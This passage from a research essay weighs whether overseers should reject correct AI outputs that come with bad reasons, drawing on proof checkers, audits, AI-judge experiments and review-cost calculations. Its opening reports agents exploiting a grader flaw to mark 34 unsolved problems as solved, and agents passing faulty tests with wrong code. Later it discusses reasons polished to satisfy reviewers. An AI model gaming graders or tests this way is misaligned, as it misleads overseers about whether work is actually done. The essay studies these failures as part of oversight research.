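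Cheating of this kind can also start without an experimenter's help. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through their shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

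Vaid's results do not transfer directly to bad reasons, because a cheat in these experiments makes wrong code pass, whereas the deadline letter gives a false reason for a correct refusal. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the behavior was far from universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In large networks of agents, all 3,055 agents that received a second problem followed the rule on it. Still, if the housing system uses old letters as models for new ones, a letter with an invented regulation could do harm even if it is filed in a folder marked "rejected".

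Deterrence probably works better on people. A company that loses a contract because its system invents regulations has a reason to fix the system, and a city official who must answer for the letters has a reason to read them. This supports penalizing the company or the official, which doesn't require the city to cancel a correct refusal.

### Rejecting the output or investigating the system

The concern that a bad reason will lead to bad decisions later supports investigating the system. The city would learn far more by testing the system in the conditions that worry city officials than by canceling a refusal it knows to be correct, which would not show whether the method is sound.

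In the worked example, a city whose system gave a right answer but a bad reason could test the system on five cases with known answers, drawn from new conditions. Five right answers would raise the chance that the system's method is sound from 0.46 to 0.98. A wrong answer on the first case would lower it to 0.07. A few well-chosen tests can therefore outweigh the bad reason, provided the city can guess what the new conditions will be.

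Investigators can also look for the cause directly. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated procedure that picks out unexpected behavior, edits the prompt, and runs each version repeatedly to see what changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

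By comparison, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the results of such edits. But Karvonen and colleagues think many of the procedure's written explanations are partly wrong or miss an important cause, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. The procedure also works only for causes that someone can change in the prompt, which would exclude, say, a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

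At that price, a city could afford to investigate every letter that gives a bad reason, but it could not reasonably delay every correct decision during the investigations.

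## When is checking the result enough?

Suppose an AI model asked to factor 8,633 answers 89 × 97 and cites a table of factors that does not exist. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right. After that check, the invented table is no reason to reject the answer. Outcome-based review makes most sense in cases like this, where checking the result is easy and does not rely on the model's stated reasons.

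Most checks are less reliable than multiplication. Suppose a check passes every right result and a share $m$ of the wrong ones. If a result had a chance $q$ of being right before the check, the chance that it is wrong despite passing is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,m}{q+(1-q)\,m}$$

In the example of the 1,000 cities, expected accuracy in new conditions was 65 percent for a system that gave a bad reason and 89 percent for one that gave a good reason. If the check misses one in ten wrong results, 5.1 percent of the results that pass are wrong after a bad reason and 1.2 percent after a good one. If it misses one in a thousand, about 5 in 10,000 are wrong after a bad reason and 1 in 10,000 after a good one. An error is still about four times as likely after a bad reason, but few overseers would discard good results over a risk that small.

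### What a proof checker guarantees

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to the factoring example. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, a close relative of the determinant. For a grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. A computer can find the determinant of an $n \times n$ grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a power of $n$. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bound from Anthropic's proof: for large $n$, the permanent takes at least

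$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations, where $c$ is a positive constant. Since $n^k$ equals $e^{k \log n}$, this outgrows every power of $n$.

Both companies also released versions in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean has a small trusted component, the kernel, which must accept a proof before anyone treats it as valid. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean code is roughly 73,000 lines long. No mathematician had gone through the proof when Anthropic posted it, but Aaronson considers a Lean version a much stricter check than journals normally demand.

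If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. It does not show that the formal statement means what the accompanying paper says. Running the kernel was therefore not enough when 17 million lines of Lean proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared on November 20. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

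Comparing the statements matters in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns readers to test such code before relying on it. The post estimates, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, though a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

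The kernel can also contain mistakes. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and Lean's creator responded by adding more checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that it is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so readers don't have to take Claude's word for it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to share that bug. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

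Lean can also check proofs about software. De Moura describes a tool called Aeneas that uses Lean to verify programs written in Rust, including the second version of con-leche. Such a proof covers only the properties someone chose to state, so a program proved never to crash can still calculate the wrong answer.

### A proof is itself a reason

Reasons still matter in these cases, because a formal proof is a complete reason for its theorem. If Claude had written only "VP ≠ VNP", it would have been just as correct, but nobody would have had grounds to believe it. Lean checks the proof, so nobody needs to check the model's account of how it found the proof, which could be vague or false without weakening the theorem. A proof that passes cannot be a wrong reason, but it can be an unfaithful one, because it may not show how the model found it, just as mathematicians' papers leave out their false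 starts.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". A journal could reasonably have rejected the paper, but that would have been no reason to doubt the theorem, because it also had a Lean proof, whose validity does not depend on the citations.

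Lean is also becoming practical for ordinary work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

### A correct result that nobody understands

Some mathematicians object that a correct proof is not enough. At a congress in July 2026, Terence Tao discussed why mathematics needs to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of the field. The mathematician William Thurston had already written in a 1994 essay that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

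This objection matters in practice because the methods in a proof can be worth more than the theorem. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs provide powerful tools for studying how hard computations are, although it is not yet clear how widely the tools apply. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proofs cannot use those tools.

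The day after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with hundreds of other results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Some of the results came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, so people could be confident of a theorem well before they could explain it.

The objection is strong where people wanted understanding. It is weaker for a software library, whose users mostly want it not to crash. Even in mathematics, it does not justify discarding a correct proof, since people can study the proof after accepting the theorem. Aaronson gives the example of Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credit the main ideas entirely to AI. They first verified the work, then simplified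 and clarified it.

An explanation that people write afterwards has to be clear and correct, but it doesn't have to follow the steps the model took. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture may have a proof that uses a more natural construction than OpenAI's. If so, the best explanation of why the theorem is true may be one that the model never used.

### Tests, later outcomes and expert opinion

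Most AI outputs do not come with a formal proof, so overseers have to use weaker checks. Software tests are usually the best of these. A tester runs a program on inputs with known answers and can easily repeat the test. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

A stated reason can help people catch mistakes that tests miss. Suppose the invented city has a program that calculates yearly income by multiplying an applicant's regular pay by 12. It passes 200 tests, all based on people with monthly salaries. Then an applicant submits a payslip for $3,000, which she receives every four weeks. Her 13 payments a year total $39,000, which is over the $38,000 limit, but the program calculates $36,000 and approves her. If its decision had included the reason "12 payments of $3,000", an official with the payslip could have noticed the mistake.

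The test itself can also be wrong. The agents in Vaid's experiments passed a faulty test by writing incorrect code, and a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have accepted the code. Mistakes can also remain hidden for a long time in code that people trust. Years of use had revealed very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel before AI models quickly found several.

When no test exists, an overseer can wait to see what happens. A lender learns whether a borrower repays, and a hospital learns whether a patient recovers. Real cases can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but too late for the people in those cases. Waiting for outcomes also misses some mistakes. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model could turn away thousands of reliable borrowers without a bad outcome appearing in the lender's records. To find these mistakes,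 the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would have to accept the losses from those who didn't repay.

Luck affects individual outcomes too. A doctor who sends a patient home without an obvious test may have made a bad decision even if the patient recovers. A long run of good outcomes is better evidence, but as the pneumonia networks showed, a system can do well for a long time by using a shortcut and then fail when conditions change.

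Agreement with experts is generally the weakest of these checks, because it compares one judgment with another. It is useful when an overseer has no better check, as with the question of whether a contract clause is ambiguous. But experts can share a mistake, especially if they learned it from the same source. They can also disagree when there is a right answer, as the physicists did about which solutions contained an error. And an expert's judgment may depend on something that shouldn't count.

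### Judges who left out what moved them

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found evidence of that last problem when they gave 31 U.S. federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support toward the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier decision that required this proof, which favored reversing his conviction, and half received one that did not. The researchers also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the court and showed no remorse.

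*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant than of a sympathetic one, although the defendant's later conduct should have been irrelevant to whether he was guilty. The earlier decision had no statistically significant effect on them. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges, and Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended.

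Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The model followed the earlier decision more closely than the judges had, and sympathy for the defendant had no significant effect on its decisions. Its votes always matched its reasons. When the earlier decision supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so only about 40 percent of the time. Grading the model by its agreement with the judges would have penalized it for ignoring sympathy, which it should have ignored. Posner and Saran are less sure that the model was the better judge, because some legal thinkers want judges to depart from precedent when it leads to a bad result. The model also worked from summaries of the longest documents.

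The experiment fits an older finding in psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Caputo cites this work as evidence that people often cannot report what influenced them, and adds that a benefits examiner may not know why she refused a claim.

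If institutions accept decisions from people whose stated reasons leave out what moved them, it seems inconsistent and unfair to reject an AI system's correct decision for the same fault. This argument counts against demanding perfect faithfulness from AI alone, but it does not show that unfaithful reasons are harmless. The judges' opinions gave defendants only legal arguments to answer and did not mention sympathy, which made its influence harder for anyone to challenge.

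AI systems are also easier to test than people. Judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, and a judge who has already decided a case cannot decide it afresh with a different defendant. An overseer can run a model on both versions of a case as often as necessary. Courts have few alternatives to taking a judge's reasons on trust, but a city that could test its housing system in an afternoon has much less excuse for trusting the system's stated reasons.

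### Checking the system instead of the decision

An overseer who can test a system may not need to judge each decision by its reason or its result. Caputo proposes that American courts review federal agencies' AI systems this way, under a standard called "deference to audit". If a court found that an agency had tested its system properly, it would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

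The agency would have to keep a dossier on the system that records its purpose, the data behind it, its error rates for different groups of people, attempts to make it fail, every later change, and the officials responsible. Inspectors from outside the agency would check the work, since an agency's own auditors may miss the same problems as the team that built the system.

Caputo prefers this to requiring an explanation for each AI-assisted decision. The explanation may not describe what drove the decision, and a court that accepts it learns only that the agency can "tell a good story about the system's outputs". The dossier would list the explanations the system can produce and their known limitations, but the system would not have to be fully explainable.

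Reasons still matter in the proposal. Suppose an update makes a disability system rely on medical evidence instead of work history, but the approval rate stays the same. Checking only the results would not reveal the change. Caputo thinks it could still be important enough to require public notice, because applicants need to know what evidence to send.

An earlier proposal relies more on records than on audits. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts well before anyone decides and continues through its effects. They argue that explanations of a model miss problems that begin elsewhere, such as an organization using the model for the wrong purpose. In the four-weekly pay example, even a perfect explanation of the program would not show who had assumed that everyone is paid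 monthly, or why nobody questioned it. Cobbe and colleagues want organizations to record the choices people made as well as the system's technical workings, so that someone could review a single decision or the whole process. They warn against recording everything, because too much information can make the important parts hard to find.

Both proposals work only if checking stays affordable. Caputo accepts that if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will just be more paperwork and the proposal will have failed. Audits could also become a formality, because an agency that knows which tests bring deference has a reason to do well on them, much as agencies have learned to write explanations that hold up in court.

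### The person who was wrongly refused

A good audit result does little to help someone whose own application was decided wrongly. Suppose the housing system approves 9,000 applications, refuses 1,000, and makes 300 mistakes in total. An auditor can truthfully report that it is 97 percent accurate. But if 250 of those mistakes are refusals of eligible families, a quarter of the refused families should have been approved.

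Reporting the error rate for refusals separately would reveal this, and so would Caputo's comparison of different groups. But a particular family couldn't learn from either whether it is among the 250. It can find out only by checking its own case, which requires knowing which facts the system used. If a family earns $34,000 and its letter lists an income of $42,000, it can see the mistake at once.

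Caputo's plan therefore keeps individual explanations for the people affected, though courts would not rely on them. A refused disability claimant would learn which evidence fell short and what might succeed on appeal. Caputo wants these explanations to give the actual reasons, not a story meant to discourage appeals. To make that more likely, an agency would check every citation against the file and test claims about what drove the decision by looking at similar cases. This partly brings back the review of reasons, which seems justified because a claimant who relies on a false explanation may spend months gathering the wrong evidence.

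Laws on credit and automated decisions already require explanations in some cases, but they do not guarantee that a claimant will get enough information to check the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because another company owned the software and claimed it as intellectual property. Without that information, the applicant could not have checked the result, even if the calculation was simple arithmetic.

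A log of what the system read would help, and it would not depend on the system's own explanation. If the log shows an income of $42,000, the family can compare that figure with its payslips. For a hardship grant, the log could show that the system read a medical letter, but not whether the letter affected the decision.

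## Can overseers tell good reasons from bad, and what does it cost?

An overseer who cannot check a result may have little to go on except the stated reason. The overseer can then mistakenly send back a correct output because its reason is bad or looks bad, or accept a wrong output because its reason looks good. Experiments in 2026 found both mistakes. Which one is more common seems to depend partly on how much evidence the overseer can see.

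### More detail, more rejections

Many organizations now use one AI model to check another's work, often with a written account of how the first model did it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a more detailed account makes the checking model (the overseer) easier to fool. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants with their price levels, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. The recommendation is either correct or breaks exactly one of the user's requirements. When it breaks one, the excerpts always include a review that reveals the problem, such as a complaint about an $80 meal.

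The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the assistant's account of its work. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, and with two versions of an account that went through every requirement. The longer version also claimed that the assistant had rechecked one requirement. In the wrong recommendations, this was the requirement that hadn't been met. In half the trials, labels showed which restaurant each review was about. Five models gave 4,551 usable judgments.

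The false claims almost never fooled the overseers, who rejected more than 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail and named the right problem in about 98 percent of those rejections. But three of the models also rejected many correct recommendations, and did so more often when the account was longer.

| Correct recommendations rejected | No account | Longest account | No account, labeled reviews | Longest account, labeled reviews |
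|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, both Claude Opus models, changed much less. Without labels, their rates rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

Chen and colleagues analyze this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Let $H$ be the share of wrong recommendations an overseer rejects and $F$ the share of correct ones it rejects. Then

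$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the overseer separates right from wrong better, and a lower $c$ means it rejects more readily. Across all five models, without labels, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent between no account and the longest one. Meanwhile $d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and $c$ from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers remained equally able but became readier to reject.

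The claim about ability is less certain than the claim about readiness, because $d'$ depends heavily on how many wrong recommendations the overseers missed, and without an account or labels they missed only about four. The experiment also cannot show whether a polished account would hide an error that no visible review exposes.

### When "not proven" becomes "wrong"

The overseers had to explain their verdicts, and they gave 934 reasons for rejecting correct recommendations. Two AI models sorted these reasons into categories, and two people who checked a sample of 103 mostly agreed with them. When the reviews had no labels, about 60 percent of the reasons were complaints that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Another 29 percent mistakenly cited evidence against the recommendation. In about 10 percent, the overseer rejected the restaurant because no review confirmed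 that it met some requirement.

Labels eliminated the first complaint, which had been the reason for about 355 rejections, but total rejections fell by only 250, from 592 to 342. Meanwhile, "not proven" rejections rose from about 60 to about 170. Some overseers apparently would have rejected the recommendation anyway and gave a different reason once the first was unavailable. Overseers' reasons can therefore be unfaithful too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their categories rest on the models' self-reports.

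Lack of proof is sometimes a good reason to refuse something. If the law requires housing applicants to prove their income, a missing payslip justifies a refusal. A court applying the *Chenery* rule can also send a decision back without declaring the result wrong. The overseers in this experiment could only accept or reject. If they could also answer "cannot tell", someone could look up the missing fact instead of redoing the work, but the researchers did not test this.

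Asking overseers how confident they are would not help an organization filter out bad rejections from the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B. It reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6's bad rejections would be easier to filter out, since its confidence was about 14 points lower when it was wrong to reject.

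Other work on AI judges supports reading their reasons as well as their verdicts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give because, in its document-checking task, a judge can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a hint given beforehand can lead a judge to treat an unresolved detail as a defect, though this may happen less when a narrow test, such as running a program, settles the question.

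### Right answers with corrupted reasons

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted a model's explanations. A DeepSeek model answered 400 questions that required facts from several documents, and explained each answer. The same model then acted as the verifier. It received the documents, the answer and either no explanation or one of four versions: the original, a harmless rewording, one with a false name or date, or one that pointed to a different answer. It then gave its own final answer and decided whether the documents supported what it had been shown.

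The original explanations changed the verifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Corrupted explanations changed its verdict (whether the output was supported) in 34 to 55 percent of cases when the instructions told it to check the explanation, and in 10 to 22 percent when the instructions did not mention the explanation. Harmless rewordings changed the verdict in at most 4 percent of cases.

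People then examined 42 of the corrupted explanations. In 13 cases, the verifier had rejected a correct answer because of the corrupted reason. In 16, it had accepted the output despite the corruption. In the rest, the corruption had also changed the answer, or rejection was reasonable. A person who did not know the verifier's verdicts reviewed ten corrupted outputs that the verifier had accepted, and rejected or doubted nine. The researchers planted these mistakes, so the counts are not error rates for ordinary use. But 11 of 100 unaltered explanations also contained claims that did not fit the evidence.

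Rejecting a correct answer that has a corrupted reason is a mistake if another program will use only the answer. But if the explanation goes out too, as the housing letter does, the overseer should not approve it as it stands. A single yes-or-no verdict cannot distinguish these cases.

Zhang and Wu therefore had the verifier judge the answer, the explanation and the whole output separately on 100 of the questions. When the explanation contained a false name or date, the verifier judged 90 percent of answers supported but only 12 percent of explanations accurate, and approved 12 percent of outputs as a whole. With separate verdicts, the city could keep a correct refusal and rewrite only the letter.

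The effect varied widely between models. Corrupted explanations changed a Qwen verifier's verdict in about three-quarters of cases and a Claude verifier's in 28 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its verdict in only 2 to 8 percent, probably because it worked from the documents and relied little on the explanation. That makes it hard to mislead, but a city that wants to find false letters would need a verifier that examines what the letters say.

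Models are also inconsistent at recognizing their own bad reasons. In one of the tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, each model had to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, written as if it were right. It then had to say whether its output combined a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. The models said yes 79 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o always did, but GPT-5 did in only 47 percent of cases, about the same as a coin toss. When the task was to write and then recognize an incomplete explanation, the models recognized it 46 percent of the time on average.

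A low score could mean either that GPT-5 missed its own mistake or that it failed to write a wrong explanation in the first place. High scores are ambiguous too, because a model that answers yes every time would score 100 percent.

### Judging without evidence

In the restaurant experiment, the overseers could compare the assistant's account with the reviews. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave AI judges only a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning written before it. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 23 percent of one set of factual questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 58 percent of them without the reasoning and 88 percent with it. The reasoning was often fluent and consistent but started from a false premise.

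Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, became stricter instead. It accepted 43 percent of the answers when it saw only the answers, and 19 percent when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 76 to 84 percent, mostly because it rejected more wrong answers. But it also rejected 44 percent of the correct answers after reading the reasoning, up from 9 percent.

In this study, a small Qwen model became more lenient when it saw reasoning, while a larger one became stricter in the restaurant experiment. This may be because the restaurant overseers had evidence to check each claim against. But the tasks and the style of the reasoning also differed, and the small model was judging its own answers.

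Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94 percent of the answers were correct, reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of right verdicts from 75 to 95 percent. The share rose because the model began to accept almost everything, including about 87 percent of the wrong answers, up from 40 percent. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94 percent. Shiromani and Richter (2026) similarly warn in *A False Average* that easy cases dominate the overall accuracy of programs that monitor AI agents, so it reveals little about the cases where the reasoning is the only evidence.

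Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably improve AI judges. By its formula for the effect of shared errors, three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach 90 percent by majority vote if their errors are independent, but only 82 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Better judges help more, although they still have biases. The same study found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 15 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

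### Do explanations make people rely too much on AI?

People face the same problem when they cannot check an answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

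People who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the correct ones and 53 percent of the wrong ones, hardly better than guessing. An explanation arguing for the answer raised those figures to 75 and 58 percent. The model's full reasoning gave 76 and 55 percent, and arguments both for and against the answer gave 68 and 47 percent. (The figures for wrong answers follow from the precision and recall that the study reports.)

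Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That seems too strong for the full reasoning. People who read the full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same as those who read arguments on both sides. They accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning, but with 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The two-sided version still looks better when accepting a wrong answer is a more serious mistake than rejecting a right one.

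Evidence is mixed in other studies on whether explanations cause over-reliance, which is following AI advice even when it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people two to four percentage points better at deciding when to follow advice. People overrode wrong advice 38 percent of the time with explanations and 40 percent without them, so the gain did not come from catching errors.

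By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could read the underlying evidence, and many used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Similarly, with AI judges, explanations seem to do less harm when the judge can compare them with something.

The two broad remedies, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), are to make people consider the evidence for themselves or to help them understand how reliable the system is. General warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test with 400 people of a standing disclaimer, highlights on words where the model's confidence was low, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but mostly without making people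 better at deciding when to trust the AI, perhaps because they began to doubt good advice too.

### What it costs to review 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 correct and 100 wrong. The reasons are bad for 90 of the correct outputs and 60 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who looks only at the reasons flags 70 percent of the bad ones and mistakenly flags 8 percent of the good ones. Someone then redoes every flagged output.

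The reviewer sends back 128 correct outputs, 63 with bad reasons and about 65 with good ones. They also send back 45 wrong outputs and let the other 55 through. If redoing the work always corrects the error, the city pays for 173 redos to remove 45 errors. The rule is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a redo (173/45).

More generally, let $w$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $f_c$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer sends back, and $f_w$ the share of wrong ones. An error must then cost more than

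$$1 + \frac{1-w}{w} \cdot \frac{f_c}{f_w}$$

redos. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Correct outputs sent back | Wrong outputs sent back | Redos an error must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 45 | 3.8 |
| Reviewer recognizes 90% of bad reasons | 146 | 57 | 3.5 |
| Reviewer flags 2% of good reasons | 79 | 43 | 2.9 |
| Reviewer flags 30% of good reasons | 306 | 54 | 6.7 |
| Only 10 of the 100 wrong outputs have bad reasons | 128 | 14 | 10.0 |
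| Only 20 outputs are wrong, with the same shares of bad reasons | 139 | 9 | 16.4 |

The system's own accuracy matters most. When only 2 percent of outputs are wrong, an equally skilled reviewer finds few errors but still sends back plenty of correct work. Recognizing more bad reasons helps surprisingly little, because many of them belong to correct outputs. Flagging fewer good reasons helps more, but the restaurant experiment suggests this is hard. When the reviews had no labels, overseers in that experiment rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations, even without an account of the work.

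If bad reasons are no more common among wrong outputs than among correct ones, the city would do equally well by choosing at random which outputs to redo. Redoing an output would then be worthwhile only if an error cost at least as much as ten redos.

Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own overseers. With a detailed account, the overseers caught a few more errors but raised many more false alarms, so showing it was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure applies if half of all recommendations are wrong. If one in ten were wrong, as in the invented example, it would be about 135.

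Whether 3.8 redos per corrected error is too many depends on the decision. If redoing a housing application costs $20 of an official's time, the rule is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $77, and wrongly refusing a family its benefit surely does more harm than that. If the system is tagging holiday photographs, almost no error does that much harm. These figures assume that the second attempt is right. If the same system redoes the work and repeats half of its errors, correcting one error takes 7.7 redos.

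### Time, delay and records

Someone also has to read all 1,000 reasons. If reading one takes a tenth as much work as redoing an output, reading them all takes as much work as 100 redos, and the threshold rises from 3.8 to 6.0. Delay also harms people whose correct decisions are sent back. An eligible family may have to wait for its benefit because a reviewer disliked one sentence in the approval. The same problem occurs in law, where an agency can take more than a year over a case that a court returns.

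Reviewing reasons also requires records. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that the record of a contested decision should answer. They include who decided, on what material and under which rule, what the decision does not establish, what must remain true for it to hold, and where someone can challenge it. A record is sufficient if it is true and a reader could use it to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and dispute it. The decision may still be wrong, and a good record helps someone discover that. In one invented example, the record states a rule and the relevant dates clearly enough for any reader to see that the system misapplied the rule.

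Software can check whether a record is complete, but not whether it is true. Brandes took a record of a disputed decision and rewrote the dissenting vote as agreement, and the false record passed every automatic check. Brandes also examined the statements of reasons that EU law requires online platforms to give when they restrict content. Of 25 published statements, each from a different platform, 18 had no written explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the field for the facts with the French word for "empty". Brandes points out that requiring a field gets it filled in but doesn't ensure an answer. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked them.

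Brandes would require such a record only when the matter was unsettled and other people will rely on the outcome. By that test, most refusals under the city's income limit need only an ordinary log, while a hardship grant deserves a full record. This limit would save a good deal of time, since most applications are probably routine.

### Reasons written to satisfy the reviewer

Once approval depends on reasons, people have a motive to make the reasons look better without improving the decisions. A company that sells the housing system could instruct it to cite a regulation and a figure in every letter because reviewers approve letters that do. A system that writes smoothly also has an advantage unrelated to whether its answers are right. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into a model's reasoning, nearly all of their AI judges became more likely to reject the answer,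 although the answer had not changed.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, polishing could remove the signal that makes the review worthwhile. If it cut the number of wrong outputs with recognizably bad reasons from 60 to 10, the reviewer would catch 14 errors instead of 45 and still send back just as many correct outputs. The city might not notice, because the letters would have improved.

Officials can polish records as well. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, in one case changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. Brandes suggests comparing a record with another that the decision-maker did not write. For the housing system, the second record could be the log of what the system read, if the city keeps that log on its own server. A reviewer could then catch a letter that cites a medical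 report the system never opened.

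## What happens when models are trained on the quality of their reasons?

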